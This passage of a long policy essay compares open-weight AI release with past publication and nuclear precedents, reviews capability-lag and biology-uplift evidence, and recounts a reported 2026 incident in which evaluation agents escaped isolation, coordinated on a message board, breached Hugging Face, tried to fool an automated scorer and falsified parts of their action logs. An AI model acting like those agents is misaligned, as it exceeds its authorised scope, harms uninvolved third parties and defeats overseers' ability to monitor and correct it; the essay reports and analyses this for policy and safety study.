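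Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, though many foreign experts doubt it, and North Korea claimed to have tested one in 2017. Nobody seems to have shown that Morland's article helped either country. But anyone using the article to build a bomb would still have needed fissile material, so the outcome is much less reassuring about knowledge that people can use with ordinary equipment.

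### Whether encryption code is speech

Encryption software needs only a computer to run. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised a way to scramble messages and wanted to publish it. He had described it in an academic paper and a program, and later added instructions in English. The State Department classed his work as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export it, and posting it on the internet counted as exporting.

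Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges sided with him. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999), rests on the point that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Fletcher replied that source code cannot run until another program has translated it into machine language. She added that if any practical function cancelled the protection of speech, people would lose that protection when they talked to a computer that obeyed spoken commands, and she expected such computers soon.

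The rules were also hard to defend because they exempted printed source code but covered the same code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Norway took advantage of the exemption by scanning thousands of printed pages of an American encryption program back into a computer.

Fletcher kept the ruling narrow. She objected to a licensing system that gave officials no clear standard, let them delay indefinitely once they had referred an application to the President, and allowed no appeal to a court. She expressly did not hold that all software is speech. The court withdrew her opinion on 30 September in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never produced a decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects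 source code, but added that judges may consider what the code does when they decide how far the government can regulate it.

### What someone gets with a model's weights

Releasing a model's weights resembles publication in that the developer puts a file online and anyone can copy it, but the recipient gets something different from what Morland's readers got. Howard dislikes the word "proliferation" for such releases.

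| | Morland's article | Bernstein's source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Anyone with some physics | A programmer | Nobody, though researchers can analyse it |
| What does the recipient still need? | Fissile material, an industry and specialists | A computer | A computer, often with several expensive chips |
| Does it do any work? | No | Yes, after translation into machine language | Yes, once loaded |
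| Can the publisher take it back? | No | No | No |
| What did officials fear? | Another country with a hydrogen bomb | Foreign targets hiding their messages | Help with cyberattacks or pathogens |

A downloaded AI model can do some of the work that a text leaves to its reader, even if the user doesn't understand how that work is done. It can also answer questions, which Plato's Socrates thought no text could do. In a laboratory, this ability could matter more than the information itself, because a beginner whose experiment fails can ask the model what went wrong.

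Fletcher's main reason for protecting source code applies poorly to weights. A model with 700 billion weights, printed at 5,000 to the page, would fill 140 million pages that no one could follow. A paper explaining how to train the model is much closer to what Bernstein wrote. But researchers do learn things from weights, including about safety, that they can't learn from outside the model, so a court might still treat releasing weights as partly expressive. American law has not settled the question. A government that wants to restrict weights would be wise to set clear standards and time limits and provide a right of appeal, all of which the encryption rules lacked.

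"Publication" is therefore the better word for the act of release, and "proliferation" for what the recipient gains. We can't judge from either word whether a particular release is dangerous, since the same file may help a million people with their homework and help one person commit a crime.

The loss of control is easier to establish. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. It permanently loses all these options when it releases the weights. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, also lists real benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on it not to change.

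Suppose that a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. A user who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the company closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3%. The user may open another account, but that takes effort and leaves traces. With downloaded weights, nobody counts the attempts, and the user can remove the filter.

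### American policy on open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reported on open weights at President Biden's request. It assessed marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that already posed by books, the internet and other tools. By this measure, a model that repeats a public textbook adds very little. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds, and be ready to act.

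That was a reasonable answer in 2024, when the best open models were weaker than they are now. Later policy moved towards openness without much of the new evidence the agency had asked for. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights and exempted open ones. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, and its action plan that July encouraged open-weight models. In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the review does not cover open models. If so, it leaves out the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

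American rules might not apply to the most important releases. The strongest open-weight models in AISI's and Epoch AI's 2026 tests came from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Censors in Mainz had a similar problem when printers in Augsburg produced the Bibles.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers usually measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model that scored about the same as the new open one and comparing their release dates. AISI did this with 70 short hacking and computer security tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older. On simulated multi-step attacks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

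| Estimate | What the testers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The three Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. Only AISI's pair of results shows the gap closing. Epoch's later cyber figure, for GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two organisations used different tests. AISI warns that its result does not show how soon open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in ability if the leading models have just moved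 ahead. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers train with those tests in mind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private tests and estimated that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even if Epoch's four-month gap were doubled, it would be only eight months.

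### A trial with 153 novices

A lag measured on test questions doesn't show how much a model helps a person do anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that for biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used a harmless virus and left out steps such as obtaining materials.

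The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Nobody taught the participants laboratory technique, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Because the comparison group had search engines, textbooks and videos, the trial directly tested marginal risk.

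Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The partial results favoured AI. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

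A factor of 1.42 is modest for most purposes, but it can matter when the possible harm is very large. Suppose an attack that would do $1 trillion of harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and AI multiplies that chance by 1.42. The expected harm is $1 billion a year without AI, and AI would add $420 million. At the ends of the interval, it would subtract $260 million or add $1.62 billion. A policymaker cannot tell from the trial which of these figures is nearest the truth, and an actual attack involves much more than a typical laboratory task.

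The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help, because far fewer people finished than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The models often gave the AI group wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did not do better. The AI group's faith in AI declined over the eight weeks, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

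None of this shows what the models of 2026 can do. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer ones arrived only in its last weeks. Later models make different mistakes, people have had more practice with them, and specialised tools for biology have appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

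### What developers say about skilled users

Developers' own statements concern a different group of people. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Still, it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its scheme.

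These statements are consistent with the trial. An expert can recognise a wrong sequence, ask a better question and use the rest of the answer, so a model that makes many errors may help a skilled team a great deal and a beginner hardly at all. The errors that held back the trial's novices would not stop a state laboratory. But such a team could already do more than a novice without AI, and the marginal risk depends on how much the model adds to its existing abilities.

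The companies' own statements are also weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A company has a commercial reason to call its model safe enough to sell, and some reason to advertise how powerful it is. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim when it concerns pathogens, because a convincing public demonstration would be dangerous.

### Vetted access

Both companies have taken a middle course between full release and keeping a model private. The public versions of Mythos 5 and Astra refuse some requests, while vetted users get more access. Axios reported that OpenAI at first limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and that it plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A bank's security team might then use the model to look for security flaws in the bank's own systems, while the public version refuses the same request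 from an unvetted user.

This checks the person, which can sometimes separate harmful uses from harmless ones even when the requests look identical. Nuclear laboratories do the same with security clearances, and the Catholic Church gave some scholars licences to read books on the Index. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who is trustworthy. Here the company decides, and a small hospital or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a bank does. Howard's fear of concentrated power applies here too, although most uses remain open to everyone.

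Vetting works only while the weights stay secret and nobody else releases an equal model. On the 2026 estimates, that period may be well under a year for any particular skill. There is also a case for open weights. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in. Its head, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replied that a gang of extortionists can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't.

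### Toner's argument for buying time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help terrorists do enormous harm but rejects lasting non-proliferation as the answer. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is her response to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards.

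Toner distinguishes two aims that are both called "non-proliferation". A government may want to track the most advanced models, which remain fairly easy to monitor because they need ever more computing power. Or it may want to keep one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands. The second aim gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing a given ability falls. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with mines and enrichment plants but eventually have to investigate anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

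Her alternative is for governments and companies to strengthen defences during the "adaptation buffer", the period after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and before everyone has it. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, producing vaccines faster, stockpiling protective equipment and improving the detection of outbreaks. For computer security, she suggests training the operators of vital systems and using the best closed models to build defensive tools. Limited controls are worthwhile if they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because they let people start preparing sooner.

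*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already set out a similar approach, sorting measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. A related essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It predicts that politicians who neglect resilience now will be forced into harsher and less effective controls later.

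Toner's account of falling costs fits the earlier chip calculations, but whether her remedy works depends on how long the buffer is. She wrote that an ability often took a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay at a year or less. Four to seven months is enough time to repair a program, but few hospitals could replace their old computers that quickly. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval. So in biology, defenders have to begin before a closed model shows the ability, or someone has to delay the release of open models.

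Early warnings can be wrong as well. In 2025 Toner, citing OpenAI's own assessment, thought the buffer had already begun because models were close to helping novices make known pathogens. The trial that summer found that models did not clearly help with the complete sequence of tasks. Her forecast may just have been early, and preparing too soon for an epidemic wastes little, since natural ones happen anyway.

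She admits that the plan may fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once. She also intends it only for misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

In computer security, defenders can have little time even after they have found a fix. Makers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. This lets anyone check the fix, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers can deliver updates sooner or keep each fix private until users have it, which requires only days or weeks of secrecy.

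## AI agents that act without authorization: the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Toner's plan for buying time addresses people who misuse AI. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari is more worried about AI that acts without anyone directing it. At a London festival in September 2023, he said that AI differed from both nuclear weapons and the printing press because it could make decisions by itself, whereas a human had decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). He developed the argument in his book *Nexus* (2024). In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about the book, he points out that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it. He has since compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

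The word "decide" is ambiguous here, since a landmine also kills without anyone choosing the victim. An AI agent with a command line differs from a landmine because its operator can't list in advance the steps it might take, whereas whoever lays a mine knows the one thing it will do. That difference remains even if Shalizi is right that language models have no goals.

Harari adds that everyone could picture nuclear war, while AI creates hundreds of threats that are hard to imagine. His examples, such as religious cults led by AI, are speculative, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented.

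### How the break-in happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. In each task, the agent was told to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, by using one particular flaw, and was warned that any other approach would fail. The agents ran in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards against models hacking, to measure their full ability.

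OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour to training in May. An agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By the end of the month, some agents had reached the internet.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, replaced the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. The incident managers had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents.

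The next day, agents started a new message board on the replacement. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to reconstruct what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

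Between 10 and 13 July, the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials that its users had exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

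Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed another incident in September.

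### What the agents were after

The models write out their reasoning before they act. METR's statements about what the agents wanted or believed are interpretations of that text, which the investigators had for about 1,300 runs.

Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. Most of their joint work went into finding a way to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

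METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs. Roughly 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. OpenAI reported instead that the agents were looking for solutions.

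A stolen answer helps with one task, whereas a way to deceive the scorer would help with all of them and make the test useless as a measure of ability. METR's reading fits the agents' messages better, since many agents had already concluded that their own tasks were impossible. But the percentages are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to classify it.

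The evidence is stronger that agents recognised they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

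### An aim nobody gave, or an industrial accident

On one reading, the agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. OpenAI asked for a particular kind of attack on a particular program, and the agents organised an attack on another company. Some also gave up their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agent hesitated to do this because it still had plenty of its computing budget left, then reasoned that the information would be valuable to many others. A system that cared only about its own score would not do this. If this reading is right, the main danger is that AI agents can pursue aims of their own, which neither the comparison with writing nor the one with nuclear weapons covers.

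The other reading is that the break-in was an industrial accident. OpenAI set the tasks, supplied the computers, disabled safeguards and failed to contain the result. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. One of his employees said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

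Treating the break-in as an accident also has a nuclear precedent, from power stations rather than bombs. The Paris Convention of 1960 makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident even if the victims cannot prove fault, and requires the operator to have insurance or other funds to pay them. A similar rule would suit the Hugging Face case, because the harm was limited and OpenAI could presumably pay for it. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces, but the companies connected their cases only after OpenAI made contact. If an unknown person had run the same agents on downloaded model weights, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

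The two readings are partly compatible, because people can be responsible for an AI agent's break-in without having ordered it, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite. The readings differ on whether ordinary good management, such as giving agents solvable tasks, isolating them better and acting promptly on alarms, would have prevented this break-in and would prevent others as models improve.

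### Evidence that would separate the two readings

OpenAI searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour. In one case it had told an agent to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent found that it could take control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended) as a failure of security.

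This finding partly supports each side, because nobody at OpenAI chose the aim but the company's rewards produced it. OpenAI also attributes the agents' cooperation to training that rewarded them for working together through an approved tool. Even the apparent self-sacrifice may therefore be a trained habit carried over to a new setting.

A better test is to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour stops. In early experiments, OpenAI found that models became more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That supports the accident reading, but the number of runs matters as well. Suppose that one run in 50 would otherwise lead to such an attack. A hundredfold reduction makes it one in 5,000, so a company that runs 50,000 agents should still expect:

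50,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10 attacks

In July, one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. But ten attempts would do little harm if the isolation held.

The most informative experiment would use the research model that carried out most of the attack. Testers could give it only solvable tasks, remove the message board and expressly forbid it to touch outside systems. If it still broke out, being assigned impossible tasks would no longer explain much of its behavior. METR could not run this test because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder reported that METR also wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether a developer's remedies address the cause. METR and OpenAI had agreed on a scope for the July investigation that excluded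 these questions.

At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not the staff. This also suggests that they were pursuing a distorted version of the aim OpenAI had given them, which was to pass the test. Evidence that agents were hiding from people to keep operating would be far more worrying, and much harder to describe as an accident at a badly run test site.

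### AI's part in building AI

Harari also argues in *Nexus* that AI may help to create better AI, whereas an atom bomb cannot invent a better bomb. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models as raters.

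Technologies have helped to build their successors before. Engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades, and steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal. These loops did not run by themselves, because people still did much of the work, and that work set the pace. If AI completes a share *s* of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project speeds up by a factor of:

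1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

For a share of 26%, that is about 1.35. Writing code is only part of research, so the 80% figure for code does not imply a fivefold speed-up. If coding used to take 40% of a project's time and AI removes four-fifths of that, the whole project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar bottleneck outside AI companies. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan (September 2026).

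A self-sustaining loop needs more than a speed-up. It resembles a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps going only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the total is:

first improvement ÷ (1 − *r*)

A first improvement of 10% then leads to a total of 20% if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, the successive improvements never get smaller. Anthropic's percentages don't measure *r*, because AI could do most of a laboratory's work even as discoveries became harder to make.

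The other evidence from 2026 does not show such a loop. Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and only slightly faster, at about 16 points a year, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

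None of this rules out a loop later. Two research questions are a very small sample, and models take months to build, so the index could not yet reflect most of the work Claude led in August. Developers have also been spending more on computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the steady rise came from AI's own contribution. Two signs to watch for are capability rising faster without a matching increase in computing power, and AI's research no longer needing people to correct it.

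### Pauses, a shelved release and outside evaluators

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside groups and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

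OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, which is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter more than the monitoring, because staff had received an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue.

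Despite the new measures, an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

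These events weaken the view that the July break-in was a single accident caused by a few impossible tasks. It could still be an accident in a broader sense, the result of a company repeatedly building systems that it can't yet contain. Stopping work is a sensible response in either case. But each company decided when to pause and will decide when to resume, and a rival that keeps working during the pause may gain an advantage. This is why Amodei also wants companies and countries to agree on the pace.

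In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who could make such decisions easier to check. METR's investigation shows how much their work depends on the terms they are given. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI extended the visit to six days and supplied a much fuller set. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits that it valued at about $400,000.

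METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates, could remove any non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

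## AI laws in force or passed by 2026: which comparison they follow

METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in on terms OpenAI had agreed to. A law could give outsiders a right to enter AI companies, or it could punish only the people who misuse those companies' products. The choice depends partly on whether the danger comes from building AI or from using it.

### The case for regulating uses

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument for focusing on how AI is used. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which gradually changed nearly everything but left people in control.

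"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. Methods may improve quickly, but most benefits and harms arrive with use, which the paper predicts will spread over decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

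Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, although it had done well in the company's own tests, partly because it considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Howard, doubt that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. A criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public profiles and then, separately, to write that employee a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and a model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences the email has to get past, such as spam filters, browser warnings and staff training.

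Their general remedy is resilience, which for them includes rules for developers. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory accident reporting, and whistleblower protection, because these help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They oppose requiring licences to build models and banning open weights. They favour open models, though they concede that these would make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

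For accidents, they compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but had no similar reason to race to build reactors, because a country that neglects reactor safety mostly harms itself. This is only partly true of reactors, since fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe in 1986, and it is less true of AI agents with internet access. In July 2026, some such agents broke into a company that had no part in the test they were undergoing.

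### Patel's comparison with industrialization

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a similar policy conclusion from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department declared it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it.

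Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialization, with thousands of uses in every industry. Factories also made chemical weapons and aerial bombing possible, but free societies banned or regulated those weapons rather than let governments take over any factory they wanted. Patel would likewise prohibit destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a person carried them out.

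His examples support more control than he asks for. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. Governments control nuclear weapons, also a product of industrialization, by controlling fissile material. Industrial societies did not restrict most factories, but they often controlled the inputs to their most dangerous products.

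Patel is more persuasive about the risk that the government itself will misuse AI. He estimates what it would cost to have a model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras. A camera produces about 3.15 million such frames a year. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which a model processes text and images, and a million tokens cost $0.10, the annual bill is:

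100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1 million ≈ $32 billion

If the price falls tenfold each year, as Patel assumes, the bill will be about $32 million after three years. Punishing misuse works badly when the offender is the state, as when magistrates used Kramer's handbook against supposed witches. So Patel also wants laws that stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance and censorship.

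Patel fears that officials would abuse a broad AI law, because a term like "autonomy risk" could cover any model that refuses an order. But the department pressured Anthropic with laws that had nothing to do with AI, including a 1950 law meant to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running. So governments would keep much of this power even if they passed no AI laws. Patel admits that he does not know how to design a regulator safe from such abuse. He would change his mind about private control if one company gained a lead that nobody could overcome.

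### Electricity and atomic energy

A government can regulate a technology's uses or the technology itself, and American history has examples of both. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) points out that no industrial country set up a Department of Electricity to write one code for everything electrical. Building codes cover house wiring, and product rules cover toasters. In 1946, by contrast, the United States put all uses of atomic energy, military and civilian, under the Atomic Energy Commission.

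Many energy analysts blame the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for slowing the construction of American reactors. Accidents, public fear and the cost of large construction projects also contributed, so the whole delay can't be attributed to having a single regulator. The original commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, a conflict that a new regulator could avoid. Congress separated the two jobs when it abolished the commission in 1974.

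Governments had a reason to treat nuclear reactors differently from toasters, whatever the merits of the agencies they created, because a reactor accident can empty a city, while a faulty toaster can burn down a house. Electricity is the better model for AI only if AI's worst accidents are also local. The Spectator Australia largely assumes they are by treating fears of malevolent superintelligence as science fiction.

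Regulating electricity by use also allowed for fire prevention, because an inspector can check a building's wiring before anyone moves in. The same article criticises Congress for making the opposite mistake in 1998, when it protected internet businesses from some state and local taxes. Amazon would probably have done well without this protection.

### Critics who say AI is not normal

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, says that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis program, but its doctors can open a chatbot today. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Such surveys have the same weakness as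 the 40% figure, because they count someone who asked one question the same as someone who asks questions all day.

Their stronger point concerns the AI companies, which are lightly regulated, know their own models and can use them for research immediately. If AI speeds up AI research enough, it will not matter much that hospitals are slow to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project expects this speedup within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of research to increase gradually, but the project replies that gradual growth can still be too fast to handle.

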